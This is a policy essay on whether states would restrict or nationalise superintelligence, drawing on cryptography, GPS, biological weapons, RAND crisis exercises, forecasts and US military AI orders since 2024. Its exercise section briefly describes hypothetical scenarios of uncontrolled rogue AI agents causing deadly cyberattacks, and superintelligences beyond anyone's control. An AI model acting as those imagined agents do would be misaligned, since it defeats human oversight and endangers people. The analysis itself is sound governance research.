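Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is the closest case to AI because an encryption method is software that anyone can copy. The main agency involved was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Strong encryption makes interception harder but helps with protection. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), a doctoral thesis on how states, firms and researchers contend over new technologies, traces what the NSA did as it lost control of the field.

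Until the 1970s, almost everyone who did serious research on codes worked for a government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon found a practical way to do it, known as RSA. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had already discovered both ideas, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of only a few years, because outsiders made the same discoveries independently.

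The NSA's most successful intervention was in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data and for private companies. IBM designed the algorithm and, at the NSA's insistence, cut the key by more than half, to 56 bits, and changed some internal components called S-boxes. Many people suspected that the agency had weakened both. The new S-boxes turned out to make DES stronger, because they resisted a method of attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. But the key was short enough for a rich agency to search. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try them all in about nine days. The same machine would need more than 10²⁰ years for a 128-bit key.

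The NSA had less success with academics. In 1977 it told an official at the National Science Foundation, which funded most public research on codes, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control of the subject. When the official challenged this, the agency settled for reviewing grant proposals. The foundation warned that these reviews would still miss a lot, since the most troublesome findings tended to come by accident from theoretical work. An NSA employee warned a professional society that papers at its next conference might break the law, but the conference went ahead.

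In 1978 the NSA used secrecy orders to try to block patents by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance researcher. Davida's university chancellor denounced the agency, the press took up both cases, and the NSA withdrew both orders. The following year its director, Bobby Ray Inman, called for encryption research to be classified from the moment it was produced, as atomic data was. A panel of academics rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system instead. Many researchers took part, and the NSA reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of the papers it reviewed.

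Export controls lasted longer. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but only a weaker grade abroad. Many firms didn't want to maintain two versions, so they sold the weaker one at home too. In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls strongly but left a copy of each key where police could get it with a court order. All but two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were negative. A researcher at AT&T then found a way to use the chip's encryption while bypassing police access. Fewer than 8,000 devices were sold, apart from 9,000 that the Justice Department agreed to buy.

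By then the controls were losing their purpose. A count in the early 1990s found 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. Philip Zimmermann's free program PGP had spread over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, arguing that code is speech. He won in the district court and before a panel of appeal judges, but the appeal court withdrew the panel's ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The White House relaxed the export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

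The restriction lasted for more than 20 years after the central idea became public. Even the FBI thought that export controls might have slowed the spread of encryption in the United States, which suggests that an imperfect restriction can still delay a technology's spread. The NSA kept trying to get around encryption after the rules changed. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that it had been secretly inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption systems. A government that lost a public fight over access to a superintelligence might similarly turn to covert methods.

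### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The law that the NSA used against Davida and Nicolai dates from 1951 and is still in force. The Patent Office sends applications in sensitive fields to defence agencies. If an agency thinks that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the government can impose a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). An order lasts one year (Patent Office notice, Federal Register, 2025), but agencies can renew it indefinitely and usually do. Inventors can appeal and claim compensation.

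The Invention Secrecy Act is unusually broad because it covers inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. The Federation of American Scientists notes that officials have not released their criteria for applying it, so outsiders can't tell exactly which technologies it affects.

According to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024, up from 4,942 in 2006. A video transcript, *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 for the following year, but without an official source. The government imposed 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, nearly three times as many as the year before. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) repeats the common figure of about 50 a year, which is about right for 2020 but far too low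 for 2024. The 356 new orders were equal to about 0.06% of the 600,000 applications the office receives each year.

The navy and air force sponsored 281 of the new orders, and the NSA sponsored two, its only ones in five years. According to the same figures, the government imposed no new orders in 2024 on private inventors whose work it had no stake in, compared with 25 in 2023. The surge is therefore poor evidence that the state is taking over independent research, but it shows that agencies still use the power.

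The Act would be a weak tool against a superintelligence project. It takes effect only when someone applies for a patent, and a developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets doesn't have to apply. To control those methods, a government would need other powers, such as export controls or the terms of a classified contract.

### Technologies that states shared or gave up

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) to guide its own forces and weapons, and launched the first satellite in 1978. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system, but the Pentagon kept the accurate signal for itself. From 1990 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so that a receiver might be wrong by 100 metres.

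Degrading the civilian GPS signal soon caused problems for the US government itself. During the Gulf War the Pentagon had too few military receivers, so many of its troops carried civilian ones, and it switched off the deliberate errors for them. The US Coast Guard then built a network of radio stations that largely cancelled the errors. Each station compared its known position with the position GPS gave and broadcast the difference, so that nearby ships could correct their own readings. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, by which time civilian industries depended on GPS and the armed forces had shown that they could jam the civilian signal in a particular region.

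The United States' restriction on the accuracy of civilian GPS lasted ten years and ended because a narrower restriction was enough. The military kept its encrypted signal and its guided bombs. A superintelligence that people reached through a company's servers could be restricted similarly, with a full version for the government and a weaker one for everybody else. Russia, China and the European Union all built their own satellite systems, partly to avoid depending on a signal that the United States could switch off. Foreign governments that were offered only a weakened superintelligence would have the same reason to build their own.

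The Pentagon hardly tried to restrict internet technology. Starting in 1969, its research agency paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The researchers published the protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, and anyone could use them. In 1983 the Pentagon moved its operational traffic to a separate network. The National Science Foundation later ran the main civilian network until 1995, when commercial companies took over that role. Sharing made sense because a network becomes more useful as more people join it, and because the armed forces could buy cheaper equipment from a large civilian market.

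Intelligence agencies exploited the internet even after losing control of it. Leung describes NSA programmes including Prism, which collected foreigners' communications from American internet companies. The companies' worldwide success made this easier because it brought much of the world's traffic to the United States. An intelligence agency may therefore gain from letting a technology spread, as long as it spreads through domestic companies.

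Biological weapons are the clearest case of a state renouncing a weapon it already had. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Most countries then agreed to ban such weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons added much for a country with nuclear ones, and worried that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. These reasons would carry less weight with a general who thought a superintelligence could decide a war.

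The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff and was hidden for almost 20 years. Leung writes that the international norm against biological weapons discouraged states from seeking military leadership in biotechnology for decades, which is right about the United States but not the Soviet Union.

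### What separates the outcomes

Four differences help to explain why some restrictions lasted: who paid for developing the technology, whether others could copy it, how large civilian demand was, and whether rivals already had it. The table shows these factors and the result for each technology. The entries are rough judgements, and those for superintelligence assume that it grows out of today's AI industry.

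| Technology | Who paid | Could others copy it? | Civilian demand | Did rivals have it? | How long restriction held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Government | Ideas easily, material with difficulty | None for bombs, large for power | Not until 1949 | Monopoly for 4 years; controls on designs and material continue |
| Cryptography | Government, then universities and firms | Very easily | Large from the 1980s | Yes, by the early 1990s | Research for a few years; exports until 2000 |
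| Satellite navigation | Military | Only by launching satellites | Very large | The Soviet Union was building its own | 10 years for the civilian signal; military signal still encrypted |
| Internet | Military, then civilian agencies and firms | Very easily | Small at first, then enormous | They could build networks | Hardly attempted |
| Biological weapons | Governments | Fairly easily | None for weapons, large for biology | Yes | US renunciation since 1969; secret Soviet programme until about 1992 |
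| Superintelligence | Mostly private investors so far | Stolen weights easily, chips and expertise less so | Probably larger than for any of these | Unknown | Not yet tested |

Private funding makes early state control of superintelligence less likely. In the 1940s the American government employed the atomic bomb's designers and owned their laboratories. The NSA could at least put pressure on the agency that funded academic cryptographers. An AI company funded by investment and sales doesn't depend on government money in this way. That could change if its costs outgrew what investors would pay, or if the armed forces became its main customer. Leung found that the American state kept more influence over aerospace firms than over biotechnology or cryptography firms, because most aerospace firms couldn't survive without government contracts.

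Frontier models are harder to copy than encryption software but easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Campaigners in the 1990s printed a working version of RSA on T-shirts, but a frontier model's weights are far too large for that. A thief can still copy the weights without building anything like an enrichment plant. Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, though Hatz notes that they are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive.

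The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but accessible may be better suited to governance like that used for genetic engineering. A superintelligence could quickly move from the first group to the second if someone leaked its weights.

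Civilian demand would make a complete ban on public use very difficult. Such demand helped end both the export controls on encryption and the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, but each change took a decade or more, and the military kept its own best capabilities. Strong demand for superintelligence would therefore most likely lead to public access to a weaker version.

The score on rivals is the most uncertain and may matter most. Controls on encryption looked increasingly pointless once foreign companies sold equivalent products. If several countries reached superintelligence within months of each other, officials would struggle to justify tight export controls for the same reason. Officials in a country that was far ahead would have much more to protect.

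How long a restriction has to last also depends on the speed of progress. The four-year atomic monopoly was short by Cold War standards, but four years would be ample if a superintelligence could turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, as Bostrom thought possible. Restrictions that historians regard as failures could then be enough for a government that needed only a brief head start. If progress were gradual, leaks would matter more, and the slower spread of the technology through the economy, which Ding emphasises, would have time to affect the outcome.

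### Why a few cases cannot give a probability

Five cases are too few to give a reliable estimate of the chance that governments would restrict a superintelligence. If someone picked five strategic technologies at random and found that governments had tightly restricted all of them, the true share of such technologies that governments tightly restrict could still be as low as 55%. At that share, all five would be restricted about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

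These five cases are also not a random sample, because writers are more likely to remember technologies that caused dramatic conflicts with the state. If governments restricted 30 out of 100 strategic technologies, and writers discussed 80% of the restricted ones and 20% of the rest, their books would cover 24 restricted technologies and 14 others. A reader would conclude that governments restrict 63% of strategic technologies, when the true figure is 30%.

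How common restriction looks also depends on which technologies count as similar. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes the adoption of electricity by armed forces. Adding electricity, railways and the telephone to the five cases would make restriction look rarer, and keeping only weapons would make it look almost universal. The five cases are also not independent, because all of them involve the United States during or just after the Cold War and the same few agencies made many of the decisions.

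Hatz adds that nuclear history happened only once and can't show what would have followed from different choices. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that are likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require nuclear weapons and AI to be closely alike, though using the comparison to estimate probabilities would.

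Leung reduced some of these problems by setting out a model before testing it on cases. She defined a class of general-purpose technologies with large economic value and a substantial effect on national security, and studied the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all three, the state came to depend more on private firms as the technology matured, and tried harder to stop those firms from spreading it abroad. Other parts of the model fit the cases less well. For example, Leung expected firms to face a public backlash for selling to the state, but found this only in cryptography.

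She also noticed that aerospace and cryptography began as defence technologies and biotechnology as a civilian one. This might explain why officials took longer to worry about biotechnology's security risks, but she judged her evidence too limited to say whether technologies with military origins generally face tighter restrictions. The question is relevant to AI, which she classes as civilian in origin.

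In 2019 Leung predicted that the American state would exert more control over AI, using tools such as export controls. Three years later, the United States imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips to China. This supports her analysis only modestly, because export controls had appeared in all three of her cases and were an obvious guess. The technologies she studied also took decades to mature, which gave firms and researchers time to organise, sue and lobby. They might not have that time with a superintelligence.

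## Crisis exercises, surveys and forecasts

In exercises and forecasts, people today consider a version of what to do about a superintelligence, a decision that the officials who guarded the atomic bomb or fought over encryption never faced. In an exercise, players respond to an invented AI crisis, and observers note which options they choose. In a forecast, specialists estimate how likely a government is to take charge of the most advanced AI.

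### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In most RAND exercises, 10 to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear a briefing on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. A second briefing then changes the situation, usually for the worse, and they make another recommendation. A session takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat a scenario with different groups. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in the first year or so, and RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

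The *Infinite Potential* series includes after-action reports on table-top exercises using the scenarios Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) also covers table-top exercises, in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers.

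| Scenario | Crisis | Sessions | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. | 6 | About 60 to 96, at the usual group size |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The culprits turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. | 4 | 50 |
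| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. States and other groups race to get similar weapons. | 10 | 119 |
| European cyber crisis | Criminals exploit a state-backed AI model. A rival model with equal abilities and few safeguards then becomes free to download. | 3 | 45 to 60 |

In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players worked or had worked for the US government, some in very senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of government people. Viral Uplift also mixed senior officials with analysts and subject experts.

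None of the four scenarios produced a main recommendation to take over an AI company. In Two Moonshots, players often wanted to help American developers with investment and looser energy rules, and to set up a framework for working with them. In Robot Insurgency, many noted that most AI talent is in private firms, so the government might need to borrow it. The European officials had more reason to confront the developer, since criminals were using its model, but their imaginary state had publicly backed and funded the company. Acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The officials also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and they saw public funding and contracts as a way to demand better information. State investment could therefore give a government more power over a company but also make it reluctant to use that power.

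Players in Viral Uplift disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, even though AI had already helped cause a pandemic in their scenario. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

Secrecy came up less than the theories suggest. Some Two Moonshots players considered giving companies access to classified data, which would probably come with secrecy rules. Viral Uplift players wanted more counterintelligence. The Europeans debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. But three of the four scenarios begin with an emergency that the public can already see. A scenario in which officials learn privately that their own country is ahead would better test whether they would hide the lead.

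Players were more willing to consider force, but their choice of target depended on whom they blamed. Robot Insurgency players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. After the second briefing, all four groups wanted to attack the AI agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted the government to set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

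In Two Moonshots, players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead to reach an entente with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. The disagreement resembles the trade-off in the two-state game, where the choice between racing and restraint depended on the size of the prize and the losses from accidents.

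### A Canadian workshop and a longer game

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible situations in 2030:

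1. AI has barely improved.
2. AI is advanced and mostly controllable but falls short of AGI, and society is vulnerable to its misuse.
3. Two or more actors have superintelligences they can control.
4. A single actor has one it can control.
5. One or more superintelligences are beyond anyone's control.

International cooperation was the proposed response to every situation involving superintelligence. The workshop's recommendations included preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable, arms control agreements, and safeguards to stop a chief executive, political leader or military faction from taking sole control. Another was to consider agreed protocols for sabotage and retaliation, which the paper connects with MAIM, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. These recommendations fit the prediction that national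 security actors would restrict superintelligence, but the restriction would come from an agreement between states and would apply to armed forces as well as companies.

The hosts may have influenced this result. CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative exists to promote international governance of AI, and the scenarios came from a background paper that participants received in advance. Canada also can't expect to win a race against the United States and China, so its officials have more to gain from limits that apply to everybody. Participants in a similar workshop in Washington or Beijing might well reach different conclusions.

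Intelligence Rising has players compete instead of advising one government. In the standard version, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort. A facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together, considering each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength. If a government team tried to nationalise a company, the outcome would therefore depend partly on the facilitator's judgement.

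*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, races to advanced AI were destabilising, and the interests of companies and states were hard to reconcile. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical to AI development, as one would expect if rivals try to steal or sabotage each other's work. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew lessons from 30 sessions of an earlier version of the game.

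The 43 games are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the lessons come from structured questioning of three senior facilitators, and dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones. The designers also built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players would be expected to see a race or a crisis in most games.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise, a bipartisan group played Washington while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing, so the Beijing side's moves are evidence about the agent rather than about Chinese officials.

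### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good at finding missing powers and plans. Players in Robot Insurgency realised that the US government had no good way to shut down dangerous robots and vehicles, many of them imported, and would depend on the owners of infected networks for information. The European officials had no agreed threshold for calling a series of cyberattacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. These gaps would matter even if the players weren't typical, because a government can't use powers or plans it doesn't have.

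An exercise can also show that officials would consider an option one might have expected them to rule out. In Robot Insurgency, players responding to a massive cyberattack weighed US cooperation with China while the attacker was still unknown, and all four groups called for it once they learned that a rogue AI was responsible.

How often players choose an option is much weaker evidence of how often governments would. Players risk nothing, have two hours, and only advise an imaginary president, whereas a real one could ignore their advice. RAND also looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so its players probably take AI more seriously than most officials do. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

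Members of a group also influence each other, so 119 players provide less information than 119 separate interviews would. For groups of equal size, the effective number of independent opinions is roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of players, *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between opinions in the same group. Nobody has published *ρ* for these games. If it were 0.3, the 119 players of Viral Uplift, in groups of about 12, would be worth about 28 people interviewed separately. More sessions would help with this problem, but they would not make the scenario itself any more realistic.

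The wording of a scenario can largely determine its result. In Two Moonshots, the American company asks for government support, so players have no need to seize the company. If it had refused to let officials examine its model, some players might have invoked the Defense Production Act. The scenario also opens with a Chinese programme, which encourages players to think about a race before they hear anything about safety. In Robot Insurgency, RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI, and the prepared material already mentioned military options and shutting down digital systems, so players who recommended shutdowns were partly choosing from options they had been given.

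RAND could measure this effect by changing one sentence of a scenario and randomly assigning groups to the two versions, but it would need many more groups than it has used for any of these scenarios. Suppose it ran six sessions, three with a cooperative company and three with a defiant one, and three of the six groups would have recommended a takeover whatever the wording. Those three groups would all get the same version one time in ten by chance, so even the most striking result possible from six sessions would be only moderately convincing.

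### Forecasts of a government project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ran to forecast whether the US government would lead the development of advanced AI. The 11 participants were six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy, whose past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory. They gave their own estimates, read each other's reasoning, looked at historical data, and revised their estimates after a discussion.

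The forecast concerned "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading teams ten times as fast at research on AI algorithms. Participants estimated the probability that a government-led project had built and acquired the system, assuming that it was first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and received the finished model to use as it wished.

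The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy specialists gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also divided the total between five forms of project:

| Form | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
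| Government laboratory | One state laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| Nationalisation | The government takes over a private project before it is finished | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

The two most coercive forms, nationalisation and legal compulsion, make up only 7 of the 34 percentage points. Three participants thought the political climate was against nationalisation, and one feared employees might resign in protest. Two said compulsion would be unnecessary because companies already want to build the system. But five thought compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

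Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if it was government-led, rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. Multiplying the averages gives a rough overall probability of 16% for military or intelligence control.

The 34% is the workshop's forecast for a government-led project, not the probability that a government would weaponise and restrict the system. If a company had to send the White House daily reports on its training, and the president could stop the work at any time, the project would still not meet the workshop's definition, because the government would not acquire the model. It also would not count if the armed forces bought the system the day after a company finished it, though three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system that already existed. A government could therefore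 use the system as a weapon and tightly limit who else had it without leading a project that met the definition. The 34% is evidence against assuming a new Manhattan Project, but it barely weakens the case for soft nationalisation.

AIR-10 is also not a superintelligence, although it might help to build one. One participant thought officials might not find it striking enough to act on and would wait for a later milestone. Four thought AIR-10 could arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had organised a project. Rapid progress, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff, gives a state more reason to take control but less time to do it.

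The historical data pointed to a higher figure. The organisers had sorted 35 American innovations into five groups, with some in more than one. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the dual-use technologies and 40% of the general-purpose technologies, but only 23% of the important AI systems. A statistical tool that weighted the five groups equally put the probability for AIR-10 at 59%, with a range of 21% to 88%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data. Those who started with the highest estimates mostly finished with the highest, and the discussion did little to bring the estimates closer together.

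They had reason to be cautious about the data. Past AI systems resemble AIR-10 more closely than a dam or a moon rocket does, and private developers built most of them. But none of those systems was nearly as important to national security as AIR-10, so the 23% may be too low for a system that officials thought could decide a war.

At about the same time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 13% probability that a government project would develop "transformative AI". This was less than half the workshop's figure but inside its 90% interval. Some of the gap may be due to the two questions' different thresholds and definitions. Both figures are much lower than Aschenbrenner's prediction of some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 would suggest. Both also date from 2025, before several events that have since made AI a more urgent concern in Washington.

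### Asking officials and the public

Forecasters can only guess what officials would do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders, who are closer to the people who would decide, but those leaders held incompatible visions of the future. To turn such views into percentages, researchers would have to ask a large and reasonably representative group of serving officials the same questions.

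The survey would need separate questions about using a superintelligence, restricting foreigners' access to it, and restricting access for domestic companies or the public. An official who wanted to keep the weights from China but let any American bank use the model could truthfully answer either yes or no to "Should the government control superintelligence?" The survey should also ask officials what they would recommend and, separately, what they expect their government to do. If most officials opposed a takeover but expected one anyway, that would suggest they thought fear of a rival or pressure from above would override their own judgement.

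Researchers could also randomly vary the scenario each official reads. One official might read that a rival was six months behind and that the developer was cooperating, while another read that the rival was level and the developer had refused an inspection. Comparing the officials' answers would show which facts affect their decisions, which is hard to learn from a few group exercises.

Public opinion could limit what officials do openly. Some of the workshop participants thought the public would oppose nationalisation, and a poll could check this. The wording would matter, because "taking over AI companies" and "keeping dangerous AI out of private hands" might describe the same policy but get very different answers. Opposition would also matter less for a classified contract, which voters might never hear about, than for a public seizure.

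Some officials may not want to admit what they would support, even anonymously. In a list experiment, one group of officials sees three harmless statements and says only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should take control of the leading AI company." If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.8, about 40% of officials support the takeover, though no individual has revealed a view. This method is much less precise than asking directly. With 200 officials, a direct question would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points and a list experiment about 25, assuming a typical spread of answers. The list experiment would need about 2,700 officials to match the direct question's precision, and few governments have that many people working on AI and national security.

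## Military and intelligence use of frontier models since 2024

Since 2024 American officials have put some of their intentions for AI into signed orders and have given soldiers and intelligence officers access to the strongest commercial models. None of these models is a superintelligence, and forecasters and exercise players have to guess what officials would do with a very powerful system. But officials have had to decide how quickly to adopt each current model, what to use it for and how much risk to accept.

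### Orders and advice

In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It ordered federal agencies to "harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards", and warned that the country could lose ground to competitors if agencies moved too slowly. Agencies had to keep a yearly list of their riskiest uses of AI, and officials had to decide which uses to forbid. AI companies could choose whether to submit their models for testing, because the memorandum did not bind them.

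Biden also gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of how much AI models could speed up hacking if misused. Such tests are hard to distinguish from weapons research, because an agency that learns which model is best at breaking into computers also learns which one to use. Chemical and biological tests raise a similar problem, and the memorandum called for safeguards so that nobody would mistake them for an offensive programme.

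A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". All 12 commissioners approved the report, but its recommendations were only advisory.

The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. A chipmaker with orders from both the AGI programme and a bank would then have to fill the programme's order first. Their definition of AGI included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is much closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. An official body had therefore advised the government to acquire something like a superintelligence before China did.

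Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, a former head of the Pentagon's AI office, argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme, which they saw as an effort by the whole of society. They agreed with the commissioners that American leadership in AGI was vital to national security, and disagreed mainly about how to organise the work.

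In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He started seven projects, each with a single leader who had to report progress every month.

| Project | Purpose | Type of use |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Combat |
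| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes | Combat |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations prepare forces for enemies that use AI | Combat preparation |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" | Intelligence and weapons design |
| Project Grant | Changing pressure on adversaries replaces fixed plans for deterrence | Coercion |
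| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get leading commercial models, at all classification levels | Office work and intelligence |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over routine administrative work | Office work |

At least five of the seven projects aim to weaponise AI. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told the department to make this a main criterion when buying them. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts, so that a company's own rules could not block a lawful use.

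President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. He also openly ordered intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. This is consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that agencies would spy on rival AI projects, though the memorandum does not mention sabotage.

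Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the June memorandum as a move from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Michael Klare, who writes on arms control, sees more caution than before in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). He considers the memorandum together with the executive order on AI security that Trump signed the same week, and contrasts both with the freedom the administration had first given AI companies. Both interpretations can be right, because a government can hurry its own staff into using a technology while watching its makers more closely, which is the combination predicted for superintelligence.

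Both presidents ordered the adoption of military AI, though they disagreed about how much process it needed, so the desire for it seems to extend beyond one administration. Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor Trump's mentions AGI or superintelligence, although both refer to classified annexes that might. The published orders direct agencies to buy and adapt what companies make, which is very different from the state programme that the commissioners wanted.

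### Contracts and classified networks

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes for both combat and administrative work. The full $800 million would be about a thousandth of the Pentagon's annual budget. It would also be far less than private investment in American AI, which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, put at hundreds of billions of dollars. The contracts gave the armed forces a working relationship with the leading developers, but contracts of this size do not suggest that the Pentagon expected a decisive weapon.

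Putting a model on a classified network is a larger commitment than buying accounts for staff, because the model has to run on approved computers inside the network. The developer may therefore see little or nothing of what users ask. The developer can still train the model to refuse some requests and write limits into the contract, but it can't easily check whether users follow those limits. This makes the wording of the contract more important, and a dispute over that wording led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic in 2026.

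Anthropic's Claude was already on classified networks before that dispute, partly through the defence software company Palantir. OpenAI agreed at the end of February 2026 to supply models for classified use. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, describe a plan to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Buying from several companies makes the government less dependent on any one of them, but it also creates more copies of frontier models to protect from spies.

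In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defence official, reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Training a model on a secret report, unlike pasting the report into a prompt, changes the model's weights, so the model may later repeat parts of the report to somebody without clearance. Biden's 2024 memorandum had warned of such leaks if agencies trained models on secrets and then used them on less secure networks.

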